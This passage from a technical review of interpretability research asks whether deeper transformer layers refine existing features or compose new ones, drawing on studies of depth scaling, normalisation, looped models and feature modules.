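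Averaging would produce an exponent of 1. Suppose each of $\ell$ layers makes $1/\ell$ of the required change, with an independent error. The errors partly cancel, so the total error shrinks as $1/\sqrt\ell$. Near the best possible output, the extra loss grows with the square of the error, so it falls as $1/\ell$. If the layers instead take small steps along a smooth path, each step has an error of about $1/\ell^2$. If these errors are independent, they add up to about $1/\ell^{3/2}$, and the extra loss falls as $1/\ell^3$.

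To test this, Liu and colleagues trained small residual "student" networks, which had 6 to 48 layers and no attention, to imitate a 128-layer "teacher" network. When all the teacher's layers had the same weights, which made its path smooth, the exponent approached 3 by the end of training. When each teacher layer had independent random weights, the exponent stayed near 1, and the students' layers made small, almost uncorrelated changes like those in Pythia. Liu and colleagues conclude that most layers in language models probably reduce error by averaging.

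The difference between exponents of 1 and 3 is weaker evidence against smooth steps than it appears. Students of the smooth teacher also had an exponent near 1 early in training, and training was much slower when the teacher gave most of the probability to a few outputs. Language models often have to learn such peaked distributions, and developers rarely train them until the loss stops falling. The toy experiments also didn't include a teacher with a hierarchical task, so they don't show which exponent would result from composition.

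Liu and colleagues accept that layers might form groups with different functions, and that averaging might happen within each group. They illustrate this with Pythia-12B and the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the answer is Seattle. They corrupted the vectors for "The Space Needle", then restored the original activation at one token and layer at a time. Restoring activations helped recover the answer in two separate ranges of layers. The earlier range seemed to retrieve information about the Space Needle, and the later one to extract "Seattle" from it. If a model spreads two dependent steps over many layers, extra layers could make each step more accurate without adding a third step. The loss would then fall inversely with depth even though the later step builds on the earlier one.

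### Trading width for depth

A deeper model usually has more parameters, which makes it hard to tell what the depth itself contributes. In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) offset the extra parameters by making the MLPs narrower as they added layers. They pretrained models of 41, 134 and 374 million parameters at various depths, then fine-tuned them on tasks that combine familiar parts in new ways. For example, a model that had seen "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence had to interpret a sentence where it was the object.

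Deeper models generalised better, even when the researchers compared checkpoints with equal perplexity or equal loss on the fine-tuning task. But most of the benefit came from the first few layers. Performance levelled off at 4–6 layers on one sentence-interpretation task, and at 2–4 layers on a simplified version of that task and on questions about US geography. Even deep models in the largest size class failed on unfamiliar sentence structures, such as clauses nested more deeply than in training.

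Csordás and colleagues cite this work as finding that depth does not help with compositional generalisation, but this overstates the results, since depth did help up to a point. The gains may have levelled off early simply because these tasks require few dependent steps. The failures on nested clauses count more against the idea that depth brings composition, because one would expect extra layers to help with those sentences.

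### Shared layers and unpredictable questions

Next-token prediction might lead models to use their late layers to refine probabilities. Csordás and colleagues tested this by training 244-million-parameter models on arithmetic problems, some to predict both the question and the answer and others to predict only the answer. The numbers in a question are largely unpredictable, so a model trained to predict them may use much of its capacity to estimate their probabilities.

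They also compared a standard transformer with MoEUT, a model that reuses the same weights at different depths. MoEUT can learn an operation once and apply it repeatedly, while a standard transformer has to learn it again in every layer that uses it. The table gives accuracy on multiplication and division problems longer than those in training.

| What the model learns to predict | Standard transformer | MoEUT |
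|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 41% | 36% |
| Answer only | 48% | 63% |

Residual erasure suggested that both kinds of model used more of their layers on the answer when they didn't have to predict the question. Even when it did have to predict the question, MoEUT used more of its depth than the standard model but scored lower, so using more layers doesn't guarantee better results. The evidence on depth use is only suggestive, because it comes from reading plots of four examples by eye.

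The training objective and the architecture both seem to matter, although the protein models that Siji and colleagues studied also had weak late layers under other objectives.

The objective may also affect where a model handles hierarchical structure. In *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers*, Jing Liu (2025) trained small transformers on sequences generated by a tree of rules, like the artificial languages in the belief-propagation experiments. Some models predicted the next token from earlier ones, while others filled in hidden tokens using the whole sequence. Liu scored each layer by how much its attention varied with the tokens' places in the tree. On sequences whose rule frequencies differed from those in training, the highest score was 0.51 for both types of model, but it occurred in the first layer of the next-token model and the last of six layers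 in the other.

The study interprets this as composition happening early in one model and late in the other. But the first layer can't by itself do several steps that each depend on the last, and its attention could vary with tree structure simply because each position in the sequence has a fixed place in the tree. The models that filled in hidden tokens also had to identify the symbol at the top of the tree, which could explain why their last layer scored so highly. The study did not intervene on the layers, so its scores are better evidence of layers specialising than of where composition happens.

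### The curse of depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, blame weak late layers on the position of the normalisation step. Most language models use Pre-LN, which normalises the stream before each attention or MLP part reads it. Older models such as BERT use Post-LN, which normalises the stream after each addition. If $f$ is an attention or MLP part, the two updates are

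$$\text{Pre-LN: } h+f(\mathrm{Norm}(h)),\qquad \text{Post-LN: } \mathrm{Norm}(h+f(h))$$

With Pre-LN, Norm divides by the stream's size $\sigma_l$, which grows with depth, so later layers respond less to a change of a given size. Sun and colleagues show, assuming random and independent weights and activations, that the sensitivity of the final stream to the first one is at most

$$\prod_l\left(1+\frac{A}{\sigma_l}+\frac{B}{\sigma_l^2}\right)$$

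where $A$ and $B$ are constants. If $\sigma_l$ grows exponentially, this product levels off. For example, with $A=1$, $B=0$ and $\sigma_l=2^l$, the first five layers bring it to 2.31, and infinitely many more would raise it only to 2.38. In this case, late layers pass their input on almost unchanged. Real growth can be slower, however, and training can make later weights larger to compensate.

Sun and colleagues tested the effect of normalisation directly by training two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in their normalisation. In the Pre-LN model, removing most layers after the first did little harm. In the Post-LN model, removing early layers did little harm, but the later layers were important. This is good evidence that late layers aren't weak just because they come last. *Mix-LN* (2024) had earlier attributed the weakness of late layers to normalisation and proposed combining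 the two kinds.

Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, trained Pre-LN models of four depths, keeping the width and most other settings fixed. They replaced each layer with the best linear map from its input to its output, and called a layer effective if replacing it raised the loss by more than 10%.

| Layers | Parameters | Effective | Weak | Perplexity |
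|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.9 billion | 12 | 0 | 13.72 |
| 16 | 1.2 billion | 13 | 3 | 13.65 |
| 24 | 1.7 billion | 15 | 9 | 13.53 |
| 32 | 2.3 billion | 18 | 14 | 13.47 |

By this count, 20 extra layers added only six effective ones. Elsewhere, the paper gives effective shares of 0.75 for the shallowest model and 0.53 for the deepest, which would mean nine and 17 effective layers, so the exact numbers are uncertain. The test is useful because a linear map can strengthen or rotate an existing feature but can't compute a conjunction. An effective layer therefore does more than refine existing features, though its additional work could include moving information between tokens, which a map applied to each token separately can't do.

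The 10% threshold is very high for this purpose. At these perplexities it corresponds to a rise in loss of about 0.26, while going from 12 layers to 32 lowered the loss by only 0.02. A layer could count as weak even if replacing it raised the loss by more than the 20 extra layers lowered it.

Muhtar and colleagues also found that layers tended to be more effective in sparser models, such as mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. ProGen3, the protein model family whose late layers did not become weaker in larger models, has a mixture-of-experts design.

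Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input of layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt l$ to slow the growth of the residual stream. It improved pretraining for models of 130 million to 7 billion parameters. But in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) tried it on a 24-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters and found that the model used its late layers less than the baseline did and reached its best accuracy at an earlier layer. Sun and colleagues warn that the method works less well with a common way of setting the initial weights, so differences in setup might explain the disagreement.

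In the same experiment, LayerNorm Scaling raised accuracy on a set of simple reasoning tasks from 34.8% to 44.4% but lowered accuracy on mathematical word problems from 13.8% to 11.0%. Better reasoning scores therefore don't reliably show that a model is using more of its depth.

*LayerRoPE* (2026) trained models with up to 512 layers, choosing the best learning rate for each method at each depth. Pre-LN models improved up to 256 layers but did worse at 512, while models with LayerNorm Scaling did worse beyond 96. These results suggest that training difficulties can stop extra layers from helping, even when a deeper model could in principle compute more.

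### Running the same layers again

Looped language models pass the stream through the same block of layers several times. According to *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), recent work treats the number of loops as a third way to scale a model, alongside parameters and training data. Researchers can also add a loop to an existing model. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) turned OLMo-2 1B into a set of input layers, a repeated core and a set of output layers, then trained it with varying numbers of repeats.

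Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, studied four looped models on school mathematics problems. In three of them, the stream soon reached a stable cycle in which each layer of the block produced its own vector, unchanged from loop to loop. Each layer still changed the stream, but a whole loop left it where it had started. Large additions from individual layers therefore don't show that the computation is still making progress.

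Each loop usually went through stages like those of a whole ordinary model. Probes worked best on the loop's middle layers, while its later layers gave the best next-token predictions. In Ouro, the model that never settled, the early layers of later loops undid some of the previous loop's prediction before the later layers rebuilt it. In another model, Huginn, probe accuracy rose for about ten loops and then levelled off, as one would expect from repeated refinement.

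But repeating a layer doesn't necessarily refine existing features. The pointer-doubling method from the theory section applies the same rule at every step, and each step depends on the previous one. A loop could therefore compose lookups until it reaches the answer, and then settle into a stable cycle. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) treats depth as the number of refinement steps applied to a shared state, so it reapplies layers of ordinary models, but the extra passes could also add steps of composition.

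Looping can also change how features persist. Many looped models shrink the old state at each loop and feed in the original input again, whereas an ordinary residual stream leaves earlier results in place. Blayney and colleagues trained small models in which a number $\rho$ controlled the shrinking. At $\rho=0.25$, a contribution falls to 1/256 of its size after four loops, so a feature lasts only if the layers keep rewriting it. These models were trained with at most 16 loops, but their perplexity stayed steady when they ran for more. At $\rho=1$, where nothing shrinks, perplexity rose when the loops went beyond the training range.

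Depth-grown models repeat layers more loosely. Training starts with a shallow model, and researchers periodically insert copies of its middle layers. The copies start out identical but can develop differently as training continues. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) compares grown, looped and standard models based on the same 1.7-billion-parameter design. Its reasoning tasks include following short chains of variables, such as finding $c$ when $a=3$, $b=8$ and $c=a$.

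| Model | Different layers | Layers run | Reasoning tasks | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 4 | 16.6% | 2.2% |
| Looped six times | 4 | 24 | 33.8% | 3.4% |
| Standard | 12 | 12 | 35.4% | 5.4% |
| Looped twice | 12 | 24 | 41.2% | 3.3% |
| Standard | 24 | 24 | 34.6% | 13.6% |
| Grown | 24 | 24 | 48.0% | 18.2% |

A standard model with 24 layers did no better than one with 12 on the reasoning tasks, though it did considerably better on word problems. Growing a model to 24 layers improved results on both. The grown model has the same final architecture and loss on held-out text as the standard 24-layer model, and it took less computation to train. The difference in reasoning must therefore come from how training organised the layers.

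The grown models also used their late layers more. In the earlier study, Kapl and colleagues applied the tuned lens to a variable-tracking task. The standard model reached its final accuracy by layer 18 of 24, while the grown models kept improving until the last layer. They take this as a sign that late layers add features needed for the prediction, although late layers could also improve accuracy by refining an existing guess.

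Their experiments on layer order are more revealing. The middle of a grown model consists of blocks of four layers. Swapping stretches of up to four of these middle layers did relatively little harm, but reversing four consecutive layers did a lot, especially when they straddled two blocks. Skipping the second layer of a block strongly affected the third, which drew on almost all the earlier layers. A block therefore seems to carry out a few dependent steps, and the next block seems to repeat roughly the same sequence. If so, the layers within a block build on one another's results, while successive blocks may refine the result or take the computation further.

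In the 2026 study, running a middle block of a grown model again at test time improved accuracy on some reasoning tasks by up to a factor of two, although the model had not been trained with loops. To find out whether the block composes, one could test the model on variable chains of different lengths. If each extra pass let the model follow longer chains, with the intermediate values appearing in order, the block would be adding steps. If the extra passes mainly corrected mistakes on chains the model could already follow, they would be refining its answer.

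## Do features form modules and hierarchies?

When researchers call a language model hierarchical, they may mean that its representations become more abstract with depth, that it computes some features from others, or that it represents nested concepts, such as "dog" within "animal". Any of these can be true without the others, and only the second bears directly on whether deeper layers create new features.

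When one concept is nested within another, the model may compute either one first. In Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder, the broad feature for words about uniqueness was built from features for particular words, so the narrow concepts came first. In GPT-2, a broad feature for "evidence" came before a narrower one for evidence in court. The model may also compute neither from the other. For example, the vector for the token "poodle" could contain directions for "poodle", "dog" and "animal" before any layer has run.

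Abstraction can peak in the middle layers instead of rising steadily with depth. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which share the pattern ABBA but no words. They trained a probe on one vocabulary to recognise the pattern from what a single layer adds to the stream, then tested it on the other vocabulary. The probe did best in the middle layers, at about the depth where the words became harder to recover. Late layers were less abstract, which fits the idea that they mainly prepare the next token.

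Removing the attention heads that Zhang and colleagues labelled as combining information also hurt reasoning more than removing random heads did. But they based the labels on how the sizes of the heads' outputs vary together from one generated token to the next, and this evidence can't show that the model computed a feature from two others.

### Scoring a set of modules

To look for modules, groups whose members interact more with each other than with the rest, researchers draw a graph in which each node is a feature and each edge joins two features that seem related. They then search for the grouping with the highest modularity score:

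$$Q=\sum_c\left[\frac{L_c}{m}-\gamma\left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $m$ is the number of edges in the graph, $L_c$ is the number inside group $c$, and $d_c$ is the total number of edge ends at the group's nodes. The squared term is the share of edges expected inside the group if edges joined nodes at random. The resolution parameter $\gamma$ is normally 1.

Take two triangles joined by a single edge. The graph has seven edges. Each triangle contains three of them and has $2+2+3=7$ edge ends, so

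$$Q=2\left[\frac37-\left(\frac7{14}\right)^2\right]\approx0.36$$

Putting all six nodes in one group gives a score of $1-1=0$, so the two triangles are the better grouping. But with $\gamma$ below about 0.29, a single group would score higher. The number of modules therefore depends partly on the $\gamma$ the researcher chooses. *ISBC* (2026) gives a real example, a graph of 16 nodes that splits into two groups at $\gamma=0.5$, three around 1 and four at 1.5.

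The score can also be high when the layers compute nothing. Suppose that 100 features pass unchanged through 12 layers and never affect each other. If edges join each feature to its copy in the next layer, the graph consists of 100 separate chains. Treating each chain as a module gives $Q=1-1/100=0.99$, which is almost the maximum.

### Active together, but not necessarily working together

Most searches for modules group features that are active on the same tokens, but co-activation is a poor measure of interaction. A football report activates features for players, referees and scores, whether or not any of them influences another. A feature that suppresses another may rarely be active at the same time as its target, so a co-activation graph would miss that interaction even if it were strong.

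Co-activation can't establish that one concept is nested in another. *Tree SAE* (2026) reports pairs of features with unrelated meanings in which the first is active only when the second is. This can easily happen if the second is active on nearly every token.

Removing a whole group of features and observing how the model's behaviour changes is a better test, but a hundred features that each independently raise the score of the same word would pass it. Showing that the features work together requires removing some and checking whether the others change.

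### Communities of SAE features

Balcells and colleagues built a graph of nearly 300,000 SAE features from GPT-2 small, linked by how often they are active together, and used a standard algorithm called Leiden to group them into communities. The simplest communities were often long chains with one pass-through feature in each layer, like the artificial chains above. In one, the features from layer 6 onwards represented "an important moment". More complex communities contained several similar features per layer, and in some a broad feature led to narrower ones. The researchers tested causation only between pairs of features, where correlation was a weak guide to the causal effect. The communities are therefore good evidence that features persist and sometimes specialise, but not that each community is a unit of computation.

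Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller search with stronger tests in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They gave Gemma 2 2B short prompts that listed three countries with their capitals and ended with, say, "The capital city of China is". They built a graph from the five most active SAE features at each token and layer, linking features in neighbouring layers if their activations over the prompt had a correlation above 0.9. After dropping features that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text, they treated each connected piece of the graph as a component. They picked out components for concepts, such as China, and for relations, such as "capital city".

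Setting the China component to zero made the model name other capitals, with Madrid the most likely. Removing the China component and amplifying the Nigeria component made the model answer questions about China as if they were about Nigeria. The table gives the average success rates on prompts worded differently from the original ones.

| Task | Concept replaced | Relation replaced | Both replaced |
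|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changing verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For countries, using only the most influential feature of each component lowered the three rates to 83%, 83% and 75%, so the other features contribute too. The components were fairly specific, except those for verbs. Removing a verb component lowered accuracy on other questions from 100% to between 63% and 73%.

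Eight of the ten country components began in the first layer, while most relation components lay in the last quarter to half of the model. Deng and colleagues describe this as a hierarchical organisation. The order alone doesn't show that the late features were computed from the early ones, and the way they built the components makes such a link hard to find. "China" appears only once in the prompt, so any two features active only on that token correlate perfectly, whatever they represent. A conjunction such as "$a$ and $b$" often has a correlation with $a$ well below 0.9. The method therefore finds persistent features well, but would miss many that a layer creates by combining others.

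Replacing both components looks more like composition, since the answer has to fit both the new country and the new relation, but the model could also produce that answer by adding scores. If the Nigeria component raises "Abuja", "Lagos" and "English" by 3 each, and the capital component raises "Abuja", "Beijing" and "Madrid" by 3 each, "Abuja" gets the highest total, 6, without any later layer having to look up the capital of Nigeria. An experimenter could test this by checking whether some later feature becomes active only when both components are active.

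### Groups of neurons with a shared topic or skill

Other researchers group the model's own neurons, which avoids the problems of SAE dictionaries. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, recorded the neurons of three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They divided the neurons and the texts into $K$ matched groups at the same time, by maximising the product

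$$\xi(F)\times B(F)$$

where $\xi$ is the average normalised activation of neurons on the texts in their own group, and $B$ rewards groups of similar size. Their algorithm moves each neuron to whichever group raises the product most, then does the same for each text, and repeats until nothing moves.

With five groups in the 3-billion-parameter model, the neurons for information retrieval were mostly in lower layers, while those for mathematics and code extended deeper. With more groups, the topics became more specific. At $K=10$, there was a programming group and a writing group. At $K=20$, there were separate groups for debugging, system software and other programming topics, and for creative, formal and professional writing.

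Yu and colleagues found a hierarchy of topics, though they call it a function hierarchy. Any method that must produce 20 groups instead of 10 will split some groups, whether or not the model has a hierarchy. The algorithm also puts every neuron in exactly one group, even if it serves several. The main evidence that the groups are meaningful is that their average activity predicts a text's category. In the 7-billion-parameter model, predictions from ten groups were 77.5% accurate, compared with 75.9% for the best ordinary clustering method. They report no test in which they switched a group off, so the groups may only be sets of neurons that respond to the same texts.

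The strongest evidence for separate modules comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each problem had a twin with a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every MLP neuron, they estimated its contribution to the answer as

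$$(z_{\text{original}}-z_{\text{alternative}})\times\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial z}$$

where $z$ is the neuron's activation and $\mathcal L$ measures the model's preference for the right answer over the twin's. They compared the top 0.1% of neurons for each pair of tasks. The overlap averaged 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% between domains. Grouping the tasks by overlap alone recovered the four domains well.

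To test causation, Han and colleagues replaced the activations of one task's top neurons with those from the twin problem while the model worked on another task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5 points when they didn't. The effect was weaker for social reasoning (7.9 against 2.0) than for formal reasoning (32.0 against 3.0). GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, showed only a division between language and everything else.

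The separation is only partial, since even tasks from different domains share far more neurons than the roughly 0.05% overlap expected between two random sets of this size. The domains also occupy the same middle-to-late layers, and only language neurons are common in early ones. The modules therefore lie at the same depth instead of forming a sequence. Task format could also explain some of the grouping, since *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found that neurons specialise by format as well as by subject.

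*Decodable But Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) found no such modules for school subjects. A probe could identify a question's subject, such as biomedicine or the humanities, from the activations of three models with over 85% accuracy. But none of the models' 939,008 neurons had more than 60% of its activity on any one of four subjects. Masking the 2% of neurons most selective for a subject harmed performance on that subject at most 2.4 times as much as on the others, on average.

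Languages were different. In Mistral-7B, masking the neurons for Chinese raised the loss on Chinese by 8.58 nats but on English by only 0.013. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that modules form where the training data was already divided by script and vocabulary.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, partly because Armstrong and colleagues chose neurons by how active they were, while Han and colleagues chose them by their effect on the answer. The 60% threshold is also strict, because a neuron must be more than 4.5 times as active on one subject as its average on the other three. Both sets of results link code with math. Masking the code neurons lowered accuracy on GSM8K word problems by 16 to 24 points more than masking random neurons did, and Han and colleagues found that code and arithmetic share neurons.

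Some hierarchies of modules come from the researchers' own classification. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, clustered the SAE features of Gemma 2 2B into 270 groups by the tasks that activate them, and showed that changing a group's activity shifts the output in the expected direction. They then arranged the abilities linked to these groups in four levels, from perception to application, guided by a classification of human thinking. As support, they found that training Pythia models on simple retrieval improved their two-hop reasoning. This shows that one skill helps a model learn another, but not that later groups of features use the output of earlier ones.

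### Votes and steps

Groups of neurons that pass a causal test can still work quite differently inside. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, used ten million prompts and the Leiden algorithm to look for communities of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that repeatedly matter to the same predictions. Each community had to pass two main tests on new prompts. Removing it had to change the prediction substantially, and keeping it while removing nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers had to leave the prediction almost unchanged.

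One community of six neurons, in six layers from layer 2 to layer 14, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel sound after "an". Removing all six changed the prediction by a median divergence of 4.99. Those six layers contain 86,016 neurons. When all were removed except the six and four others that rank among the most important on more than a fifth of all prompts, the median divergence was 0.053.

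To see how the six work together, Shilov and colleagues tried all 64 ways of keeping or removing them. The table shows the average divergence on 100 prompts.

| Neurons kept | Divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer 14 neuron produces most of the effect without the earlier five, so it can't depend on them much. But the group also works without it. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, and we would expect it if several layers reinforce the same result. In another community, which copies a name from earlier in the text, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. That neuron is essential, but the result doesn't show whether it is a step in a chain or the strongest contributor.

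Small communities of this kind explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. For 3.3% of prompts, a single community covered 12 or more layers. Most communities handled common phrases or suppressed particular words, and only 3.7% involved retrieval and computation. The search covered only the last token and used frequent patterns, so it would miss a module that works across several tokens or runs rarely.

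### Pooling the tokens of a word or phrase

In *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) tested whether models join pieces of words into words, then words into phrases, with each phrase having a stable representation at some layer. At a chosen layer, they replaced the vectors of all the tokens in a word or phrase with one vector, such as their average, and ran the remaining layers on the shorter sequence. This should do little harm if the model already treated the word or phrase as one unit.

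The researchers tried it on models from 124 million to 8 billion parameters, using only questions that the model had answered correctly. The table shows how much accuracy at naming a word from its definition dropped when they averaged the tokens of each word.

| Depth of pooling | GPT-2 Large | Gemma 2B | Qwen 3B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2% | 23.5% | 12.3% | 25.0% |
| 25% | 4.9% | 16.2% | 8.6% | 5.9% |
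| 75% | 2.6% | 31.0% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 10.6% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

Pooling whole phrases sharply reduced performance on questions about synonyms and broader terms, where the prompt has little other context. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that models spread composition over many layers and keep processing individual tokens well into the middle layers.

They also report that larger models are more fragile, but the evidence for this is weak. At a quarter of the depth, the average drop over four kinds of pooling was 13.6% for Qwen 3B and 10.0% for Qwen 1.5B. In Llama, however, the 3-billion-parameter model was affected more than the 8-billion-parameter one. Model families also differ in how they divide words into tokens, so comparing across them doesn't isolate the effect of size.

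In three of the four models above, the damage shrinks with depth, which fits Lad and colleagues' four-stage account, in which models join tokens in the early layers. Some of this decrease would happen even without that early stage, because by the late layers the last token's vector already contains the necessary information from the other tokens. The damage also depends heavily on the kind of pooling. At 75% of the depth of Llama 3 8B, averaging lowered accuracy by 3.4%, while keeping only the last token's vector lowered it by 60.4%.

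These results are evidence against the idea that a model replaces its tokens with words and then phrases, layer by layer, but they are much weaker evidence against features computed from other features. In a phrase like "red sports car", only the vector at "car" can represent the whole phrase, because each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. Averaging the three vectors mixes the one at "car" with two incomplete ones. The model could also use attention at the end of the question to combine the three words, without ever forming a separate vector for the phrase.

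### Nested concepts in the activations

Models represent nested concepts. According to *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), earlier work by Park and colleagues found that a category such as "dog" has one direction for being a dog and a small subspace in which each breed is a point.

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked for such structure in the intermediate layers of four Llama and Qwen3 models. They used chains like Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia, and learned a separate linear map for each level, from the vector of the narrower concept $s$ to that of the broader one:

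$$R_r(s)=W_rs+b_r$$

Running the map backwards gave a direction for each broader concept, such as "part of Asia". Each new item was then assigned to the concept whose direction had the largest inner product with the item's vector. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy ranged from 52% for research topics to 93% for organisations, even though the data included only relations that the model already knew.

The directions also affected the model's answers. For example, subtracting "part of France" from the vector for Paris and adding "part of Germany" was meant to make the model prefer Germany. Edits of this kind succeeded in 35% to 67% of cases, depending on the domain. Each domain had its own subspace of around 150 to 250 dimensions, out of several thousand, but Sakata and colleagues found that the hierarchy had a similar structure in all of them.

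None of this shows that the model computes "Asia" from "Eastern Asia". A single layer could retrieve both from "Japan" and write them at the same time. The edits don't rule this out, because they change the vector at every layer at once. A better test would change only "part of Eastern Asia" at one layer and check whether "part of Asia" changes in later layers.

The same caution applies to trees that a model has to navigate. *H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) asked models to find paths through small binary trees, and recovered each node's depth and its distance to other nodes from a few dimensions of the stream. Removing those dimensions from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model sharply lowered its accuracy, so the model uses them. But the activations came from the final written path, after the model had reasoned at length in text. The model could have worked out the tree over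 hundreds of tokens, computing little of the hierarchy within one pass through the layers.

### How modules would differ under refinement and creation

Repeated refinement can produce a module that spans many layers. Its members represent nearly the same thing, are active on the same tokens and can partly replace one another. The chains in GPT-2 and the six neurons for "an" are examples. Such a module may be causally important even if only its first layer created a feature.

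Composition requires a later module that uses the output of an earlier one. The modularity score is poorly suited to detecting this because it ignores the direction of edges, and edges between modules lower it. Suppose that one of the two triangles above computes which state Dallas is in, and the other finds the capital of that state. The edge between them carries the intermediate answer. Deleting that edge would break the computation but raise $Q$ from 0.36 to 0.5.

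Testing for composition therefore means changing the earlier module's output, leaving the later module alone, and checking whether the later module's output changes to match. The model's answer changed in this way when Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California. Deng and colleagues could run this test by replacing the China component in early layers only.

Because language neurons appear in early layers, Han and colleagues suggest that these neurons parse the problem and pass the result to the reasoning modules. Yet disrupting the language neurons lowered accuracy on the other domains by less than half a percentage point, which is surprising if reasoning depends on them. The experiment may have been too narrow to test this dependence, since it disrupted only the top 0.1% of neurons for contrasts such as singular and plural. A model can solve most arithmetic problems without getting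 such contrasts right.
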